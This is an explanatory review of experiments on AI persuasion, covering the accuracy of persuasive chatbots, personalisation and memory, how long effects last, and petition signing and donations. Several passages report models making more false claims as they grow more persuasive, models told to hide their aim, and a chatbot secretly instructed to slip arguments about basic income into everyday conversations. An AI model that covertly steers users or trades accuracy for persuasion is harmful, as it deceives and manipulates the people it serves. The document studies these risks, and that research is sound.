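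Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI models as canvassers in three countries and found that the models persuaded far less when they couldn't use facts. Chen, Kalla and Le's stronger objection is to experiments like this one, because forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. The same could be true of the version of the conspiracy experiment without evidence. Limiting the AI to human length and speed avoids part of this problem, since the AI could still use any facts.

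### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from their conversations. It rated 81% as accurate, and its scores largely agreed with professional fact-checkers'. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

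The effect is clearest in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, which moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while an average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of ones it can state accurately. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The model they told to make things up was no more persuasive either, but this was a weak test of lying because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

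Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The researchers conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

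AI can be persuasive without being less accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from Costello and colleagues' 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories true and one misleading. In those conversations, the AI was usually arguing against something false, so it had plenty of true facts to choose from. A chatbot that must defend whichever side its operator picks won't always have as many.

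## Personalisation and memory

A persuader can fit an argument to a person by answering her stated objections, but it may also know something about her before the conversation starts. If the campaign for the bus lane shows parents an advertisement about air quality and commuters one about journey times, it is choosing an audience for each advertisement. If it has an AI model write a different letter to each resident on a list, it is tailoring messages to profiles. A chatbot that turns to delivery times when the shopkeeper mentions her vans is adapting within the conversation. If it recalls three weeks later that she was worried about her rent, it is using memory.

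Personalisation can mean choosing who sees a message, tailoring the message to its reader, or remembering what someone said in earlier conversations. When a political campaign does any of these, people often call it microtargeting. Evidence that one method works is not evidence that the others do, because they need different information. To choose an audience, a campaign must know which advertisement works on whom. To tailor a letter, a model must correctly guess what, for example, a retired teacher who votes Conservative wants to hear. Memory is useful only if the person comes back and has said something worth remembering.

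### Choosing who sees which advertisement

Microtargeting became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) considered an experiment by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) the most extensive test of such methods up to then.

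According to MIT News' *Study*, researchers first gave more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were universal basic income and the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. The team used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. In a second phase with more than 5,000 participants, some saw the advertisement that had worked best overall, some saw a random one, and some saw the one the model picked for them. A control group again received only the basic information.

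Matching advertisements to one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective at changing support for a policy than showing everyone the single best advertisement. This gain depends on people responding differently to the same advertisements. In an invented example, one advertisement moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 2, while another moves Democrats by 2 and Republicans by 5. If the parties are equally large, showing everyone the first advertisement has an average effect of 4 points, while showing each party the one that works better on it has an average effect of 5.5.

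Matching advertisements to people on as many as four characteristics worked no better than matching on one. The extra characteristics may add little useful information, or the model may have had too little data to use them. Dividing participants by ideology, age and moral values at once leaves few people in each group who saw any given advertisement, which makes predictions less reliable.

The gain also varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company selling goods through Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign rarely learns whose opinion it changed. A company that runs a chatbot might learn this more easily, since users sometimes reveal in their next message whether an argument convinced them.

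### Writing a message for a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it wrote a new message for each person. Their 8,587 American participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument for one of four positions, on subjects such as NATO and sanctions on China. Some people received a message based on between one and nine of their own facts. Others received a message based on facts that were wrong for them, a generic message, or no message. Everyone then answered five questions about their support for the position.

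The generic message moved people by 6.2 points out of 100, compared with 4.8 for a message tailored to their own profile and 3.1 for one tailored to the wrong profile. Only the difference between the generic message and the wrong-profile message was statistically significant. On two issues, the generic message clearly beat the one tailored to the right profile: China (11.9 points against 7.3) and NATO (8.4 against 5.6). Giving GPT-4 more facts made no detectable difference.

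Perhaps the best arguments for a position are much the same for everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may represent the views of particular groups poorly, or may treat everyone in a group as if they held its most common view. A message written for young Democrats could then seem stereotyped to them.

Two studies that reached a more favourable conclusion about personalisation relied on people's judgments of the messages. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked people in the UK how persuasive they found ten political advertisements. They also measured each person's openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty and self-examination. In two experiments with real advertisements, people gave lower ratings to those whose style did not match their openness. The effect was less than half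 as large when ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements for people high or low in openness, and when the older GPT-3 rewrote them, it could have been due to chance.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw the messages. But they count anyone who rates the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, and people can do that without changing their opinion. They justify using ratings by citing the meta-analysis that linked ratings to attitudes. That meta-analysis found the link by comparing people, so it doesn't show that messages with higher ratings change attitudes more than messages with lower ratings.

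*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments with 1,788 people. Extraverts tended to prefer iPhone advertisements that an AI model had written for extraverts, and people who valued loyalty preferred climate speeches that appealed to it. Matching the message to the person showed no clear benefit when the message was about exercise or the trait was agreeableness. In one experiment, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay about $33 more for an iPhone after seeing the advertisement for extraverts. In a later experiment, where each participant saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech, matching still raised the ratings but had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay or donate.

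In one of these experiments, telling people about the tailoring did little to change their ratings. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, likewise found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-matched political advertisements.

| Study | What the researchers personalised | Main comparison | What they measured |
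|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, as MIT News reports | Which existing advertisement each person saw | The best single advertisement | Effect on support for a policy |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | The text, using demographics and politics | A generic message | Effect on support for a position |
| Simchon and colleagues | The fit between an advertisement and the reader's openness | Advertisements that fitted less well | Ratings of persuasiveness only |
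| Matz and colleagues | The text, using personality, values or motivation | Mostly messages written for other kinds of people | Ratings and stated willingness to pay or donate |

The choice of comparison may matter as much as the choice of outcome. Simchon and colleagues compared messages that fitted the reader with messages that fitted less well, as Matz and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts also found a small advantage for tailoring on this comparison. Messages written for the reader's own profile had an effect 1.7 points larger than messages written for the wrong profile, although this could be chance. But a campaign that did not tailor its messages would send everyone a good general message, and in their experiment that message had the largest effect.

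Teeny and Matz objected that this result does not rule out effective AI tailoring. According to the summary in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), they argued that tailoring to demographics shouldn't persuade people who attach little importance to their demographics, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their result is not conclusive and expect future experiments to find some advantage from tailoring. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one.

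### Profile data in a conversation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence for tailoring. In the study, 900 Americans each held a written debate of about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, on subjects such as school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random and gave some opponents, both human and AI, the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

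When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than for people who debated a human without it. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that were not tied. Without the information, GPT-4's odds advantage over humans was 22%, which could be due to chance. Humans who received the information did no better than humans who didn't.

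Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. They gave some models the person's initial rating and written explanation. They trained others partly on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. They also gave the reward model the same data. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the methods added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect.

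Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. The 81% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the personal data. The better comparison is with plain GPT-4. Personal data made the odds 1.49 times as high (1.81 ÷ 1.22), which corresponds to winning about 60% of untied comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25.

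The different scales do not explain the rest of the gap between the two results. By a standard conversion, odds 1.49 times as high equal about 0.22 standard deviations (SD), whereas an increase of 0.43 points is less than 0.02 SD if the ratings have an SD of 25 points.

Sample size probably explains some of the difference between the two studies' estimates. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates in each of their two AI groups, and the plausible range for their 81% figure is 26% to 161%. Statistically significant results from small experiments are often too high, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of conversations, so their range is much narrower.

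The debate format may also have made the profile unusually useful. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make few arguments and had to choose them well. Participants were also defending a side they had not chosen, so their messages revealed little about their own beliefs. In the British experiments, people spoke for themselves, so even a model without a profile could soon learn their views. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had personal data, and they suspect it raised different issues instead. Their finding is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment has tested it.

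Arguing for a side may also change people's own opinions. In every group except the one that faced personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Their opponents therefore had to overcome the effect of participants' own arguments, which a chatbot that simply talks to someone about a policy does not have to do.

Apparent benefits of personalisation can disappear when researchers add a comparison group. Yazan and colleagues report that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues identified personalisation as the most effective strategy when they looked back over three of their election experiments. A fourth experiment included people who received no personalised answers, and there was no significant difference. Yazan and colleagues also note that every persuasive conversation in one of the experiments on conspiracy theories was personalised, so that experiment could not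 show whether personalisation helped.

### What five days of memory changed

A simple form of memory is to give a chatbot a written summary of a user's earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed their personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the researchers added a summary of the previous days' conversations to the chatbot's instructions. For another, they added a description based on a questionnaire about the person's personality, life events and hobbies. A third group's chatbot had no personal information and kept nothing from one day to the next.

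People rated both personalised chatbots as much better informed about them than the chatbot without personalisation. Most of the other changes came from repeated contact. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. The table compares each kind of personalisation with the chatbot that had none.

| Outcome | Memory | Questionnaire data |
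|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No difference | No difference |
| Perceived competence and usefulness | No difference | No difference |
| Willingness to follow advice | Lower on the first day, then a similar rise | Lower on the first day, then a faster rise |
| Accepting impossible suggestions in a test | No difference | No difference |
| Accepting plausible suggestions in the test | Higher | No clear difference |
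| How personal people said their conversations were | No difference | No difference |
| Personal details counted in transcripts | Faster rise | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking the chatbot for advice | No difference | No difference |
| Comfort asking other people for advice | No difference | Higher for experts; possibly for friends |
| Approval of seeking advice from chatbots | Lower | Lower |
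| Approval of seeking care from chatbots | Lower | No difference |
| Approval of friendship with chatbots, or of telling them intimate things | No difference | No difference |
| Regret, creepiness and appropriateness | No difference | No difference |
| Liking for the chatbot and confidence in one's own abilities | No difference | No difference |

Memory cannot explain the lower willingness to follow advice on the first day, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. But it had the same instructions for personalising answers as the chatbot with questionnaire data, and these instructions may have made its advice less welcome.

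The result most relevant to persuasion comes from the test of suggestions, in which people looked for new uses for a household object with the chatbot's help. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted more of its plausible ideas, but not more of its impossible ones. Memory may make people somewhat more receptive without making them gullible. But the finding about plausible ideas was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct exploratory results for the number of outcomes they tested, so it could be a fluke.

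The chatbot gave advice but never argued for one side of a disputed issue, so the study contains no evidence of attitude change. Five days may also be too short for memory to affect closeness. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which access to past chats made people more inclined to see an AI as a friend rather than a tool, but did not make the AI more appealing to them.

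### Personal examples and a friendly tone

A chatbot that remembers someone's job or hobby can use it to explain things. Yazan and colleagues call this contextualisation and tested it alongside warmth in an experiment with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Each participant approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

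Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared arguments against the experts in every conversation. It either gave plain explanations or said it would use the person's background and then drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used emojis and praised people's questions. Afterwards, everyone made the decision and rated the experts again.

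The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal examples or warmth made it about 7 points less persuasive. An assistant with both would have been about 14 points less persuasive if these losses had added up, but it was only 3.6 points behind the plain version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that references to someone's background seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one. They also suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments by making the answers longer without adding anything about the flood budget.

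People's decisions did not follow the same pattern. With every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and the differences between versions could be chance. No group made the decision twice without talking to an assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

The personalisation in this experiment was obvious. People might respond better to a chatbot with months of memory, which could choose a suitable example without saying why. However, when Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to conceal its tailoring, its messages were still no more persuasive than generic ones.

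### From memory to trust to persuasion

Memory could make a chatbot more persuasive by leading people to trust it. According to social penetration theory, people grow closer as they tell each other more about themselves. A chatbot that remembers what a user has said might encourage the same process, so that the user feels known, trusts the chatbot, and accepts its arguments more readily.

The size of this indirect effect is a product:

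persuasion through trust = effect of memory on trust × effect of trust on persuasion

If memory raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations (SD) and each additional SD of trust made a conversation 3 points more persuasive, memory would make the conversation 0.6 points more persuasive through trust. If either effect were zero, memory would not increase persuasion in this way.

The evidence that memory increases trust is weak. Akbulut and colleagues did not find that memory made people feel closer to the chatbot or consider it more competent. Yazan and colleagues measured trust directly, but they tested personal examples and warmth rather than memory, and found no detectable effect of either on trust. They cite earlier research in which personalisation increased trust in product recommendations and health services, where the benefit of a system that knows people's needs may be more obvious.

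The effect of trust on persuasion is also uncertain. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who thought the assistant was competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it lost less. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after people made their final decisions, so some participants may have called the assistant competent because it had already convinced them. The conspiracy experiments also found a link between trust in AI and persuasion, but people who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade.

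When Yazan and colleagues multiplied the two links together, the indirect effects of personal examples and warmth were close to zero. A stronger test would randomly vary trust, perhaps by having some people spend a few days using an assistant that makes obvious mistakes, and would measure trust before the assistant starts to argue.

Memory could also make a chatbot more persuasive without building trust, by helping it choose which argument to use. In the experiment by Velez, Liu and Clifford, arguments worked best when they targeted a belief central to the person's attitude, and a chatbot with weeks of notes might know that belief before the subject comes up. People also told the DeepMind chatbot more about themselves over time when it had memory, which would give it more information to use. But such notes may add little once people explain their views in the conversation.

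None of the experiments described here gave a persuader weeks of memory and then measured how much it changed attitudes on a disputed issue. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants used the same assistant for eight weeks, but the researchers varied its instructions, not its memory.

A trial of memory would need to separate the effect of a user's familiarity with a chatbot from the effect of the information it has about them. After several weeks with one assistant, participants could discuss a policy with either that assistant or a new one, with or without notes from their earlier conversations. If the notes made both assistants more persuasive by the same amount, the information would explain the gain. If the familiar assistant was more persuasive than the new one even when neither had notes, the relationship itself would have an effect.

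Such a trial would be expensive. If answers varied as much as in the conspiracy experiments, reliably detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 1,850 people in each of the four groups, or 7,400 in total. The researchers would have to recruit many more than that, since almost 10% of the people who began conversations in the DeepMind study dropped out within five days.

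## How long the effects last and whether they change behaviour

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of the conversation. Several teams have followed up with participants weeks or months later, and a few have tested whether a chatbot can get people to sign a petition or donate money.

### Opinions weeks and months later

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recontacted Americans who had discussed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with an AI model (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, some of whom argued about it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). The table compares their follow-ups with those of studies described earlier.

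| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy issues | One month | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| Chen and colleagues | Tuition and benefits for illegal immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | More than a month | 34% |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | About 38 days | 49% |
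| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories of the participant's choice | 10 days and two months | No detectable decline |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | British policy issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the roughly 4,055 people who had discussed policy issues, typically about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

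The effects probably don't fade at a constant rate. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001), but 14% remained. This suggests that most of the change in opinion fades early and a small part lasts much longer. The inference is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different AI models.

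The result is also relevant to the theory that people who think hard about a message keep their new opinions longer. The AI's long, instant messages gave people less chance to think of counterarguments than the humans' short, slow ones did. On that theory, the AI's effect should have faded faster, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

### Beliefs that stay changed

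Conspiracy beliefs seem to be an exception to the general pattern. In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, average belief 10 days and two months after the conversation was within a point of its level immediately afterwards. About 14% of participants did not answer the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points, compared with 16.8 immediately after the conversation.

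Someone who learns that a document was forged may have little reason to trust it again, while someone whose view on rail fares has shifted by a few points may soon hear the other side. Changes in how people feel about political parties may be the least likely to last, because the news reinforces their existing feelings every day. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect had disappeared a week later. The study cites earlier research in which the effects of conversations between humans from opposing parties also faded.

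Two other experiments found no decay after two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 participants, those who had a reflective conversation with an AI became, on average, more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Their gain over the control group was just as large 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement were, if anything, slightly larger after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants and its follow-up result was barely statistically significant. Two weeks is too short to show whether either change would outlast the effects in the table.

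### Three ways to calculate what remains

The percentages in the table are less comparable than they look. Chen and colleagues compared the treatment and control groups at both times and divided the later difference by the earlier one. Lin and colleagues instead asked how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × starting opinion

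Both changes are measured from the person's opinion before the conversation. If b were 1, people would have kept the whole change, and if it were 0, the later change would be unrelated to the earlier one. For preference between Harris and Trump, b was 0.34, so someone who had moved 10 points further than a similar person was about 3.4 points further along a month later.

When Lin and colleagues compared the groups at follow-up, 26% of the original effect remained, which they could not distinguish from zero. They defend the other method with simulations in which it detected lasting effects in 85% of cases, compared with 41% for the simple comparison. But the method relies on a correlation. If some people change their answer for other reasons and stick to the new one, the formula treats them as evidence that persuasion lasts. The 34% is therefore weaker evidence than a lasting difference between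 randomly assigned groups would be.

A third calculation includes only the people who talked to the AI. In the study by Rabb and colleagues, their average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 during the conversation and had risen to 70.3 about 38 days later. By this calculation, 80% of the fall remained, whereas the formula used by Lin and colleagues gives 49%.

Most of the gap arises because belief in the control group also fell over the month. People who give strong answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. The 80% therefore includes a decline that would have happened without the chatbot.

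### People who drop out and people who want to please

Follow-up surveys miss people who don't return. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if the same kinds of people return from each. Even then, the people who return may differ from those who don't. For example, someone who enjoyed the conversation may be both more willing to answer another survey and more likely to remember the arguments.

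In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of 5,198 participants (66%) returned after five weeks. If everyone else had gone back to their original opinion, the remaining effect would be 0.66 × 57%, or about 37%. Under this deliberately pessimistic assumption, the result would be close to the one-month figures from Britain. When Lin and colleagues made the same assumption about the 16% who didn't return, their estimate fell from about a third to a quarter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained after several adjustments for dropout.

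Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rabb and colleagues tested for this by telling one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving counterarguments. These people could easily guess which answer the researchers preferred. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after a conversation than in the control group, and by 9.3 points more than in the group that only read the warning. The warning alone therefore lowered belief by about 3.8 points relative to the control group.

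This is good evidence that most of the effect was real, although several minutes of argument with a chatbot probably put more pressure on people than one short statement. After a long attempt to convince them, people may feel it would be rude not to change their answer.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* points out that an effect still present months later is hard to explain as politeness. That argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those 11 points may never have been a change of opinion. If so, the conversations changed opinions less than the immediate results suggest, but a larger share of that change lasted.

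### Do advertisements fade faster?

Chen and colleagues provide the closest comparison with advertising. Over five weeks, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, and the effect of the teacher's video fell from 0.349 to 0.196, so the chatbot kept about 57% of its effect and the video about 56%. Whether the chatbot had claimed to be a human or an AI made no detectable difference after five weeks.

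A three-minute story that the researchers picked for its persuasiveness may stay in the memory longer than a typical advertisement. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary 30- to 60-second advertisements in their second experiment, but measured their effects only immediately afterwards. The effects of other campaign methods seem to fade too, judging by the few early contacts that Kalla and Broockman could follow to election day.

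Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these follow-ups mostly tested one conversation on each topic. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot had little effect, but the chatbot argued only when it could do so without arousing suspicion. Regular, open arguments might have a different effect.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. The researchers assigned each person one of several real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model that had been told not to reveal its aim then tried to persuade the person to sign. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

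Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition on a separate page by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They also gave participants several chances to help the organisation financially.

| Action | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition, first experiment | 12.8 percentage points more people |
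| Signing the petition, second experiment | 19.7 percentage points more people |
| Giving part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the organisation | 8p more on average |
| Leaving money with the organisation when offered another charity | 11.3 percentage points more people |
| Directing 25p to the organisation, second experiment | 6.1 percentage points more people |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p a click | 2.3 more clicks |

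The clicking task was the only one that required tedious effort, and its result was the least robust. That result lost statistical significance when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

The researchers reviewed other experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own experiments were comparable to those of canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. But the experiments they reviewed differed widely in their subjects and settings. Neither new experiment had a group that read a written appeal, so they don't show how much of the increase required a conversation. A paragraph about the petition might have persuaded many of the same people to sign.

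### Facts do less for action than for opinion

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

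The first experiment found a similar difference between opinions and behaviour. Instructions to use information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions. But they raised signing by 12 percentage points, about the same as the 13 points for other instructions.

Part of the explanation may be that the AI changed some people's opinions and other people's actions. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Someone who has long wanted more protection for woodland doesn't need facts about trees, but may just need to be asked and shown where to sign. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the American election, where the AI changed candidate preferences mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters and raised the stated likelihood of voting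 mostly among supporters of the candidate it argued for.

The researchers also found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second). Eight results are too few to rule out a strong relationship, since a standard calculation gives a plausible range from about −0.6 to 0.8. The difference between the strategies is better evidence, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. A developer who tested only whether a chatbot changed opinions could therefore misidentify the most dangerous version.

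### Giving to Save the Children

*AI out-persuades expert humans* includes a contest in which an AI and 18 professional canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children by text chat. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, followed instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. This strategy also relies on facts, but they concern the effect of the action rather than the seriousness of the problem.

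After the conversation, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors who had talked to the AI also gave more.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 points, down from 14.7, with a plausible range from 2.2 in the canvassers' favour to 5.0 in the AI's. Even the top of that range is about a third of the original lead.

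This may not matter much to a charity that already has the money from the first donation, or to a campaign that already has a signature. If a chatbot shows someone a payment button or a petition at the end of a conversation, its effect only has to last a minute, but using a chatbot to influence an election depends on what people still think weeks later.

### How much a free pound shows

Participants were giving away money they had just received from the researchers. Most people would probably find it harder to give a pound from their wages, and harder still to enter their card details and agree to a monthly payment. AppcoUK's canvassers raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each. That average excludes people who refused, but it is much larger than the most a participant could give in the experiment.

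The petition experiments provide a little evidence about higher stakes. Among people with bonuses of £2 or £4, the AI increased donations by 12p. If the two groups were equally large, that is 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% across all bonuses. So the effect didn't shrink much relative to the bonus, but £4 is still a small sum, and nobody had to give up money they already had.

The contest is better evidence about the relative skill of the AI and the canvassers, because both asked people to make the same easy decision. But the canvassers had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not use their faces or voices, which removed much of what makes them effective. The AI's threefold advantage in a text chat therefore doesn't mean it would raise three times as much as a canvasser at the door.

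### Votes

Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among those who talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland, the differences ranged from about 6 to 10 points. Each figure compares two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of one AI compared with no persuasion.

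When the researchers recontacted the Americans, the difference for Harris was still 3.0 points, but the difference for Trump had disappeared. These results also come from survey answers, and none of the chatbot experiments described here has checked whether people voted, or for whom.

Researchers could test whether a conversation with an AI makes people more likely to vote in the United States, where public records show who voted. They could randomly assign registered voters to have a conversation or not, then look them all up after the election. If about 60% of the control group voted, reliably detecting an increase of one percentage point would take about 38,000 people in each group, or fewer if researchers also used records of earlier elections.

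Which candidate people vote for is harder to study because the ballot is secret. Researchers can compare official results between areas, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with digital advertisements, but for a chatbot this would only work if a large share of each area's voters talked to it. If 1% of voters did so and 5% of those switched to its candidate, the candidate's share would rise by 0.05 percentage points, far too little to detect among the ordinary differences between areas.

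## How often persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot could persuade people by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. Usage records and campaign figures from the same year give some idea of how often people bring up politics themselves.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a phone app. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks, participants did small paid tasks on the service, such as planning a trip, so they would get used to it before the persuasion began.

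The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Impressions of autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue against the user's view of universal basic income | Impressions of autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Open argument against the user's view of universal basic income |

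Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The researchers chose basic income because it should be an easy subject to persuade people about. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many people have no firm opinion, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or the effects of AI. An AI company might also have a reason to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

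The hidden instruction told the chatbot to explain basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted. The researchers tested different wordings on real messages from the first four weeks and kept one that made the chatbot raise the subject often without seeming forced. During the experiment, another AI model checked each mention and removed closing paragraphs that seemed out of place.

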